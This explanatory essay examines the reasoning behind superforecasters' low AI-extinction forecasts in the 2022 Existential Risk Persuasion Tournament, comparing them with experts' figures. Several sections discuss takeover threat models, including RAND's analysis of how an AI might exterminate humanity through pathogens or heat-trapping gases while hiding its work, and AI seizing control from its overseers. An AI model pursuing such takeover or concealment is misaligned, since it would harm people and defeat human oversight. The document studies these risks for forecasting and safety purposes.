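# The reasoning behind superforecasters' sub-one-percent AI extinction forecasts

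## The forecasts and how they were obtained

Existential risk researchers disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In a comparison that Hadshar compiled with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 10% chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2120, and James Fodor gives 0.0005%. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of very accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical and economic. In 2022, FRI asked a group of them for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 0.38%. AI specialists in the same exercise gave 3%.

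The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Ezra Karger, an economist and the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of a large group's views on existential risks and found none. Much of the public debate relied on Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*.

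Forecasting tournaments normally score people against what happens, which is difficult when the event is human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The XPT therefore supplemented scoring by having participants explain their forecasts and try to change one another's minds. FRI published the results in 2023 in a report of some 800 pages. A later article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

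### Who took part

The tournament had 169 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and Hadshar's post both list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Hadshar's table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two totals, and that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. This does not affect the medians, because the institute gives the number of people behind each one.

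Tetlock's earlier research had identified the superforecasters from their answers, over a year or two, to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk, came from universities, industry and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publication record and work history. Around 30 of the participants specialized in AI.

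Neither group is a random sample. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who were willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by readers in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The effective altruism movement treats extinction risks as a priority, so this difference could have pushed the experts' figures up. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. The experts' 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

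Selection also affected the superforecaster sample, possibly in the same direction. Three superforecasters Karger approached declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers and did not expect to enjoy the questions. If others declined for the same reason, the median for all superforecasters would be even lower than the one FRI obtained.

### Four stages, and what the money was for

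In the first stage, each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage it merged the teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other on an online platform. In the last stage, every team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, and participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

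During the discussion, the superforecasters' median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final median was still about eight times as high. The change is hard to attribute entirely to persuasion, because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out along the way (51% against 19%, according to figures cited by a reader under FRI's announcement). Karger also puts little weight on the convergence.

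FRI set grant money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate answers to the shorter-run questions. The bonuses used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected reward when they state what they really believe. FRI also paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. It could not check the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, so it could not reward their accuracy. For those years, participants gave their own probabilities without pay, then could earn money by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, a method FRI calls reciprocal scoring. The headline figures, including the 0.38%, are the unpaid personal probabilities.

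Alexander doubts that tournament incentives explain much about why the forecasts are so low. People used to winning tournaments might shade their answers towards survival, since nobody collects a prize after an extinction, but survival would hardly distinguish the two camps. A 0.38% forecast of extinction gives survival a probability of 99.62%, and a 3% forecast gives it 97%, so survival to 2100 would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03. Waiting to see whether humanity survives, the most natural test of these forecasts, would therefore settle almost nothing.

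### The two outcomes and the medians

The XPT asked about two outcomes, and the difference between them matters for nearly every argument about the forecasts. An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. That is more than 800 million people in a world of about eight billion. Alexander notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

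AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000, which would leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive. An AI that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive and would count only as a catastrophe. An AI that took permanent control of the world but left its inhabitants alive would count as neither. Ord's term, existential catastrophe, includes such cases because it covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is one reason why his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are estimates of different events.

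Hadshar gives the following medians. Each is the probability that the outcome will have happened by the end date.

| Outcome | Group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
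| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In relative terms, the two groups disagree most about the near future. The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters' median. The ratio falls to about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight for extinction by 2100. Going by the medians, more than nine-tenths of the superforecasters' extinction risk for the century falls after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds of the experts'.

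Although their forecast for AI extinction was low, superforecasters rated AI the most likely of the specific causes of extinction in the tournament, well above nuclear war at 0.074%. They thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, however (4% by 2100, against 2.13% for AI). Superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about risks with no past record to supply a base rate (how often events of that kind have happened). For extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, where the geological and astronomical record supplies one, both groups gave a probability of about 0.004%.

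### What a median conveys and hides

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size. With 88 superforecasters, it is halfway between the 44th and 45th answers. A few extreme answers barely affect it, which is a good reason to use it in a tournament with some careless participants, but it also hides a worried minority. If 80 forecasters said 0.38% and eight said 20%, the median would be 0.38%, while the average would be about 2.2%, nearly six times higher. These figures are invented, but a commenter under Hadshar's post quotes one participant who reported having put AI extinction at 22%.

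The median also depends on which superforecasters are counted. After the tournament, 78 of them filled in a further survey. The median of the forecasts those 78 had given in the tournament for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. Leaving out about ten people therefore lowers the median by some 40%, without any change in anyone's reasoning. The second decimal of 0.38% is not meaningful, and "around a few tenths of one percent" is a fairer reading.

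As a commenter on the announcement explains, FRI's confidence intervals are for the group's median forecast, so they can be narrow even if every member is very unsure. The medians for different questions also can't be combined like one person's beliefs, because they may come from different people. Dividing the superforecasters' median for AI extinction (0.38%) by their median for AI catastrophe (2.13%) gives 18%, but perhaps no participant believed that an AI catastrophe had an 18% chance of ending in extinction.

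Another doubt is whether people can express probabilities this small. FRI put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When FRI asked the same people again after showing them the known probabilities of rare events, like death by lightning, the median was one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Part of the drop was probably due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When FRI cut the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the smallest that remained. Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. People who work with probabilities should be less easily swayed, but nobody has measured by how much, and their forecasts could be either too high or too low.

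### The written rationales

Participants explained their forecasts in written rationales. FRI asked each team to summarise the main arguments from its discussions, and Hadshar grouped all the teams' arguments, with quotations, under six questions: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have a plausible means of killing so many people, whether it would have an incentive to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would conflict with those of humans, and whether humans would give it power. Most of the questions have separate lists of arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

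This is the best public evidence of what superforecasters were thinking about AI in 2022, though it is indirect. By the later stages the teams included experts as well as superforecasters (one rationale refers to "the team's AI expert"), so an argument for a low forecast may have come from an expert. Summarising also introduced errors. One team's reasons for lower forecasts included the idea that an AI might make the planet uninhabitable by cooling it to suit its computers, which is a reason for a higher forecast. Karger cautions that FRI's own account of the debates, which research assistants distilled from roughly a million words on AI, depends on how the researchers understood them.

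The more serious gap is that the rationales list arguments but not how much weight each person gave them. One team calls the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction, but how often people made the argument doesn't show whether their forecasts would have been much higher without it.

Two forecasters can give the same probability of extinction for different reasons. Suppose one thinks there is a 4% chance that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity arrives by 2100, and a 10% chance of extinction if it does. Another thinks such AI is 80% likely to arrive, but that extinction is only 0.5% likely if it does. Both report 0.4%. If they learned that the AI was certain to arrive, the first forecast would rise to 10% and the second to 0.5%. The first was low largely because the forecaster doubted that such AI would arrive in time, while the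 second rested almost entirely on the belief that people would survive it.

These two people look the same in the Forecasting Research Institute's table. A later project by the institute, with 22 participants, examined the reasons in more depth. Its skeptics put the probability of a broader class of AI disasters at about 0.1%. Anyone who wants to rely on the low forecasts needs to know which arguments keep them low, how likely those arguments are to be wrong, and how much to raise the forecasts to account for that.

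## The case that AI could not kill nearly everyone

The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Some forecasters doubted that an AI could kill that many people or would have a reason to. One team thought this was perhaps the most common argument.

To exterminate humanity deliberately, an AI would need both the ability to kill everyone and a reason to do it. It might have one without the other, and a forecaster who is sure that AI will lack one of them can dismiss this scenario. Extinction as a by-product of something else is harder to dismiss, because it requires no motive to kill anyone.

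### Remote people and the cost of reaching them

In one rationale that Hadshar quotes, a team gives the population of the Sahara as two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes as about ten thousand. The Sahara alone holds 400 times the threshold of 5,000 survivors. Even if everyone else were dead, an AI would have to kill more than half the people in uncontacted tribes to bring the total below that threshold. Other teams mentioned small islands, jungle villages and remote parts of Papua New Guinea.

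Killing people also becomes harder as fewer remain. One team wrote that nuclear weapons or a pathogen could kill most people by striking cities, but that the isolated groups left over would be increasingly difficult to eradicate. Another team concluded from the effort needed to track people down that an AI would have to focus explicitly on extinction to achieve it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that because people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, an AI that devastated the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors.

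Some of the teams' examples are stronger than others. The Sahara shows that people can live in very harsh places, but many people there live in towns and trade with the outside world, so a disease or a collapse in trade could reach them. Uncontacted tribes are better protected from both, but they are small. One team wrote that humanity would survive the most extreme bioweapon if a single tribe fully isolated itself. The species may survive that way, but if all uncontacted tribes together have ten thousand people, a single tribe probably has fewer than 5,000, which counts as extinction under the XPT's rules.

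AI also differs from the tournament's other dangers, such as a plague, because it could search for survivors. Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that this may be why participants gave AI the highest extinction risk. The difficulty of a search matters less if machines can do it with few resources, and none of the rationales that Hadshar quotes includes an estimate of the resources needed.

Forecasters who gave higher probabilities of extinction suggested several ways AI could kill nearly everyone. Some said an AI could release a pathogen, deliberately or by accident, and others cited self-replicating nanomachines. One team pointed to the disruption during COVID as a sign of how much harm an AI could do by controlling supply chains. Another expected AI to develop technologies that nobody has yet thought of.

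A more skeptical team answered that designing a new pathogen takes knowledge as well as intelligence, and that much of this knowledge comes only from laboratory experiments. Someone would then have to make and spread the pathogen, perhaps without help from the people it was meant to kill. The supply-chain reply also applies much better to catastrophe than to extinction, since people who buy nothing from outside wouldn't starve when deliveries stopped. The reply about technologies nobody has thought of is the hardest to assess. It weakens the claim that no means of killing everyone could exist, but it doesn't show how likely such a means is.

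### RAND's test of the ability claim

The most detailed public test came in May 2025 from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer explains that his team began with a hypothesis close to the XPT argument, that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any scenario to make AI conclusively an extinction threat. The team then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try.

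The team judged that because people are so widely dispersed, humanity would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Extinction by pathogens was harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the XPT threshold. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND researchers could neither say whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. This supports the XPT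 teams' argument that the last survivors would be hard to kill, though less strongly than the teams put it.

Dispersal would not protect people from the third threat, extreme warming caused by industrial gases. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and Vermeer's team concluded that enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth, even for uncontacted tribes. In the RAND report, they call this "a true extinction threat" but say it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

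Studying threats one at a time may also make survival look easier than it would be. According to the passages in The Sociable, RAND's authors recognised that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill nearly everybody. They added that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, including a natural one. The XPT extinction question covers these later deaths only if they happen before 2100 and AI still counts as their cause.

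The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that the critics should have offered a concrete alternative. Both have a point, since RAND's three cases can't establish that every method would fail, and the objection doesn't identify one that would succeed. But RAND had already found one physical method that distance wouldn't protect people from, so the claim that AI could not kill nearly everyone is in doubt even without an unknown technology.

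RAND's team listed four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people or hide from them, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. The last requirement is RAND's strongest support for the XPT argument, because at present an AI that killed most people would probably lose its electricity and data centres before it could kill the rest.

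Automation would weaken this protection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI systems that depend entirely on people to restore them after failures cannot outlast those people, while sufficiently autonomous systems can keep expanding as the human population declines. The model is theoretical, so it can't be used to predict when AI will become that autonomous, but it means that AI's dependence on people today is poor evidence of how dependent it will be in 2080. An AI able to run its own power stations, mines and factories would also have more of the equipment needed to reach remote places.

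### Whether an AI would have a reason

Some XPT teams gave reasons why an AI that could kill everyone might not do so. One compared people in remote places with raccoons, which nobody would expect an AI to exterminate because they pose little threat to it. Villagers in Papua New Guinea, the team argued, also pose little threat. Another team thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to turn into raw material. A third team pointed out that space has far more resources than Earth, and an AI might prefer to control people rather than kill them because they could be useful to it.

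Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would not want to leave clever antagonists behind, particularly ones who could build other AIs. This is a much stronger reason to attack engineers and governments than to hunt down people without electricity. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer that responds to the XPT argument, adds that remote groups are harmless only as long as they don't start rebuilding civilisation. An AI could wait until then to attack them. Since rebuilding would take a long time, much of this danger would fall after 2100, outside the period the forecasters were asked about.

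Economic theory gives the motive claim some support. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is stronger than humanity, has different goals, and must choose between trading with people and stealing from them. The AI cooperates when people can credibly punish theft. Otherwise, it takes some but not all of what they produce. People can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on, and a patient AI then does better by paying them in advance.

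The model shows that a selfish AI would not necessarily kill people. But the AI in the model holds back because people make things it wants, and the results get worse for people as their bargaining position weakens. An AI would have no reason to rob or protect a tribe that produces nothing the AI could use. If the AI wanted the tribe's land, the incentive to trade would do little to keep the tribe safe.

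A person could also supply the motive. The raccoon comparison applies to an AI pursuing its own goals, not to one whose operator wants everyone dead. The Observatory puts more weight on an AI's capability than on whether its goals match its makers', because a system powerful enough to take control would also be dangerous in the hands of a bad actor. People who want to kill all of humanity are surely very rare, but one XPT team noted that a single careless actor might be enough to create a dangerous system. The motive claim depends as much on how many people have access to such a system as on the typical AI's goals.

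### Armed states and better defences

Another team doubted that an AI would get as far as hunting survivors. It argued that an AI would first have to take over chip supply chains, mines and robot factories, and that people would try to stop it during the takeover. The team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as possible opponents. A commenter under Hadshar's post saw this as a reason to trust superforecasters over AI specialists, because if extinction requires a war between AI and humanity, forecasting it is partly a question of geopolitics, where superforecasters have a track record. However, nobody has a track record of forecasting wars against an AI.

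Armies can resist a rogue AI only if they notice the threat. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes a series of checkpoints on any path from rogue AI to extinction, and treats them as warnings that the danger is becoming urgent. Governments would then have time to respond, unless the AI could hide what it was doing, an ability that RAND made one of its four requirements. The value of military resistance therefore depends heavily on how well people can monitor the systems they build.

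The Observatory objects more directly that a conqueror rarely has to kill most of the people it wants to control. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or hire them with stolen money.

The example is better evidence about control than about extinction. Germany occupied the Netherlands and left most of its people alive, as the XPT teams would expect of a conqueror with no reason to kill everyone. In the discussion under the post, a defender of the Observatory's position answers that a ruler who controls a population can easily kill it if he wants to, as many genocides have shown. So the Rotterdam case weakens the claim about military resistance but not the claim about motive. Whether an AI could win such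 a contest is still in dispute. A review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists it among three questions the book does not settle.

AI might also help defenders. One team argued that it could make a nuclear first strike less likely as well as more likely, that tiny armed drones might be vulnerable to anti-drone weapons, and that AI that helped design bioweapons might also make countermeasures easier. The team acknowledged that drone defences lag several years behind drones and that producing vaccines at scale takes time. Hundreds of millions of people could die because of such a delay, but it matters less for extinction, since the defence would only have to protect a few thousand people somewhere. The argument assumes that the defenders' own AI systems keep working for them, which is much less certain if the attacker is an AI of the same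 kind.

### Extinction that nobody aims at

The argument so far assumes an AI that hunts people down, but several XPT teams described extinctions in which the AI isn't trying to kill anyone. One suggested that an AI told to prevent metal corrosion might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere without concern for living things. Another imagined an AI cooling the planet to suit its computers. Others mentioned AI systems that convert the Earth's matter into computing equipment, or that fight one another for control of the future and wipe out people as a by-product. Soares made the general point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

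The survivor examples don't rebut these scenarios. Remote people are safer from disease because they meet few outsiders, from economic collapse because they buy little, and from attack because they threaten nobody, but none of this protects them if the air or the temperature changes everywhere. An uncontacted tribe might even die first, because it has no sealed buildings, stored food or means of producing oxygen. People in well-equipped bunkers would have a better chance, but the teams based their numbers on people living in deserts and jungles.

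The raccoon comparison has the same problem. People have driven many species to extinction without hunting them, by clearing their habitat. Raccoons do well around people, but a species that needs undisturbed forest would have made a less reassuring comparison. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, uses a harsher one, in which human extinction could be as incidental as the deaths of insects on motorways. But traffic kills enormous numbers of insects without wiping them out. The outcome depends on how much of the environment the AI changes, which neither analogy can settle.

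A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an AI is already beyond human control. Let *d* be the chance that it sets out to kill everyone, *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries, and *e* the chance that it makes the planet uninhabitable without trying to kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then

*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *e*.

With invented values of 5% for *d*, 20% for *s* and 4% for *e*, the total is 4.8%. Deliberate killing contributes one percentage point of that. The logistical argument lowers *s* and the raccoon argument lowers *d*. Even if both arguments were completely right and *d* fell to zero, the total would still be 4%. A forecaster who wants a much lower figure needs a separate reason to think *e* is small.

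Vermeer, of RAND, writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be immensely hard to carry out. In the scenario that uses gases to heat the planet, an AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from people who would otherwise intervene. This is good evidence that a system people still control would not cause extinction through a careless slip.

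The number of people in the Sahara is weaker evidence against the XPT teams' scenarios. An AI that removed oxygen to protect metal would be changing the atmosphere on purpose while indifferent to the resulting deaths, so "accident" and "intent to exterminate" don't cover all the possibilities. It would need to hide its work only while people could still stop it. But it would also need industry on a planetary scale, a use for that industry that conflicted with human life, and enough time to do the damage before 2100. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive late, or to be regulated effectively, can reasonably consider all this unlikely, for reasons unrelated to the Sahara's population.

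Some people who take the danger very seriously still expect survivors. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls low-effort and very speculative, assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and concludes that large fractions of humanity would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely. A commenter on Soares's post puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people nearer 50% than 99%. These personal judgements show that someone can accept the XPT's survivor argument, at least in outline, and still think that AI threatens most of the people alive.

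### Losing control and surviving

The survivor argument doesn't cover a world where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. A commenter under Hadshar's post asked what the forecasters would have said about this outcome. Someone who was not there when FRI set the questions replied that FRI had probably chosen extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define precisely.

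The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and AI extinction much less likely. Alexander infers that they thought AI was more likely to kill many people but leave survivors than to kill everyone. He suggests three explanations: people fight a war with AI and win, an AI too limited to kill everyone causes a disaster, or AI defeats humanity but lets it continue in some form. All three count as survival under the XPT extinction question, even though humanity has been defeated in the third.

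Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment does not require a disaster, because people could hand decisions to AI systems one by one, each time for a sensible reason, while remaining numerous and well off.

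For a given dangerous process, the paper assigns separate probabilities to avoiding extinction, avoiding permanent collapse and keeping control. It warns against multiplying the three together, because the outcomes may share causes. But it follows from these definitions that the chance of avoiding all three outcomes can't be higher than the lowest of the separate probabilities. If, for example, those were 99% for extinction, 90% for permanent collapse and 70% for keeping control, the chance of avoiding all three would be at most 70%. Better evidence about remote survivors could raise the 99% without changing the 70%.

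The Observatory calls loss of control the most important threat from AI, and argues that extinction could follow by any means and over any length of time. A superforecaster could accept this argument and keep the 0.38% XPT forecast for 2100, because an extinction in 2300, for example, would not count towards it. But for anyone deciding how much to worry about AI, the date when people lost control would matter more than the date of extinction.

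## The case that dangerous AI comes late and people respond in time

When the XPT closed in October 2022, no AI system could have overpowered humanity, and many forecasters doubted that one would exist soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. Many also expected people to notice the danger as it grew and deal with it. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the less worried participants typically held both views. They thought progress would slow, researchers would probably work out how to give AI systems human values, and people would not use systems they knew to be risky.

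### Why progress might stall

Much of the progress that impressed forecasters in 2022 came from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance had improved fairly predictably with scale, a pattern known as scaling laws. Hadshar quotes several teams that doubted scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do roughly everything people can. One team called current research a dead end for AGI. Another expected AGI to need at least one paradigm shift, and probably a few, and said the timing of scientific breakthroughs is extremely hard to predict.

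Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes a more careful version of the argument. Earlier machine learning methods also greatly expanded what computers could do, then ran into their limits. Progress of this kind follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, so people can't tell from the early trend when it will level off. This is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is near or that it is far away, since progress could level off before or after AGI.

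Other teams named particular obstacles. They said that most human behaviour has never been digitised, so most problems would have no training data, and that a system that does one task well may not be able to do many. One team, citing a note by the research group AI Impacts, calculated that spending on computing power would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 if the trend continued. The team thought this was more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

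Forecasters who expected AGI sooner pointed to Gato, a single system from the AI company DeepMind that could do many tasks. One forecaster listed four other recent systems and argued that, ten years earlier, most machine learning researchers would have thought them very unlikely by 2022. The forecaster added that anyone who still believed AGI was far off would need to be very confident in their own theory of intelligence.

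A member of another team suspected that most of the team might be drastically underestimating AI. This forecaster thought there were probably obstacles that more data and computing power couldn't overcome, but saw a fair chance that there weren't. That chance matters a great deal for a forecast as low as 0.38%, because a forecaster could be 90% sure that scaling will fail and still get most of the extinction risk from the other 10%.

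### Attacks, wars and failed predictions

One team argued that attacks would slow the development of AGI and at times reverse it. The attackers could include governments, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners who want the computing power. They might corrupt a system's training data or sabotage the building that houses it. The team's examples make delays plausible, but many attackers would rather steal a valuable system than destroy it, and a stolen copy would be harder to control. A team that listed wars as a possible cause of delay noted that they could also speed up development through an arms race.

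The teams put more emphasis on the poor record of AGI predictions. They cited about 75 years of optimistic claims about AI, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. One team wanted to give little weight to Yudkowsky because of his past errors and extreme confidence. Some forecasters also thought that Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was too optimistic about technology.

McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, found this suspicion of hype hard to dispel. In a passage quoted in the comments on the first of Hadshar's posts, he said it was easy to see why people who follow AI through headlines would see decades of overstatement. But he thought the AI industry had quickly switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which industries rarely do. During 2022, the Metaculus date for a weak form of AGI moved six years closer.

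A bad record is a reason to discount the people who made the predictions, but it doesn't supply a better date. If experts have always said that AGI is 30 years away, their saying so again is weak evidence for either 30 years or 80. The superforecasters' record on the tournament's short-run questions doesn't settle whose dates to prefer either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts did about equally well overall.

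### The dates they gave

The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. The question asked when a single system would pass four tests:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise;
- do well on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

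The AI experts' median was 2046. Both groups were very unsure, with 90% intervals of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the experts. Karger emphasises that the two groups agreed in expecting great progress within a few decades.

Passing these tests requires far less capability than causing extinction, and the superforecasters gave very different answers when FRI asked about AI in other ways. One tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined as AI that coincides with a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. Hadshar gives these medians.

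| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" (four tests) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (substitutes for human labour) | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (growth above 15%) | 3.8% | 15% |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and only nine answered the question about advanced AI, so their medians could easily have been different. Twenty-three answered the later survey.

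The superforecasters' answers are also inconsistent. In the same survey, their median probability was 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070 but only 3% for economic growth above 15% in some year before 2100. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the median for 2100 would be at least as high, because the definitions match and the later deadline allows 30 more years. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Many of them had probably not settled on a date, or on what they meant by AGI.

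Late arrival can't by itself explain a forecast as low as 0.38%. If dangerous AI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, roughly the forecast for Bostrom affirming AGI, the chance that it doesn't arrive lowers the extinction risk by only a quarter. If the chance of arrival is 13%, the risk falls by a factor of about eight, but a forecast of 0.38% still implies only about a 3% chance of extinction if the AI arrives. When FRI asked the superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at just 1%.

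In a follow-up project in April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and a concerned group of 11 AI specialists. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the skeptics' final median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Existential catastrophe included extinction and a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

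The two groups nevertheless agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The skeptics gave it a 90% chance, and the concerned group gave it 88%. Both groups defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The groups disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that even an AI able to do most cognitive work would still need people for a long tail of tasks. This argument is better than the claim that AGI won't arrive this century, because AI could do most office work by 2060 and still be unable to overpower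 anyone for generations. But the skeptics needed that delay to last centuries, and Rosenberg and colleagues list the reasons for such a long delay as a question for further research.

### Keeping AI away from weapons

If powerful AI does arrive this century, people could still refuse to let it control anything dangerous. One forecaster whom Hadshar quotes applied this argument to nuclear weapons. The forecaster argued that nuclear war has built-in delays, so an AI's faster decisions would bring no benefit, while a misread sensor could start a war by mistake. Generals could accept this argument without caring about humanity's long-term future, because an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for their own side too. Another team expected that a person would always have to approve the AI's important actions.

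Other forecasters replied that armed forces will give AI a larger role because they want to decide faster after a suspected nuclear attack, and might mistakenly believe that AI is less likely than people to launch by accident. Another rationale described militaries as overconfident and often ignorant of how their own new technology works. Both sides agree that handing nuclear weapons over to AI would be foolish, but they disagree about whether armed forces will avoid doing so when they are afraid of a rival. The history of the arms race gives some support to each side.

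Efficiency is a stronger motive for handing decisions to AI outside the armed forces. One team expected people to give AI responsibility because doing so was efficient and convenient, until AI was making decisions about the systems people need to survive. No single step need look dangerous. A person can also keep the job of approving an AI's proposals but lose the ability to check them, especially if it makes hundreds a day and nearly all of them are good. Some companies let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) act without approval for each step, which is evidence that ordinary businesses will give up some oversight for efficiency. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear command, where one mistake could do far more harm.

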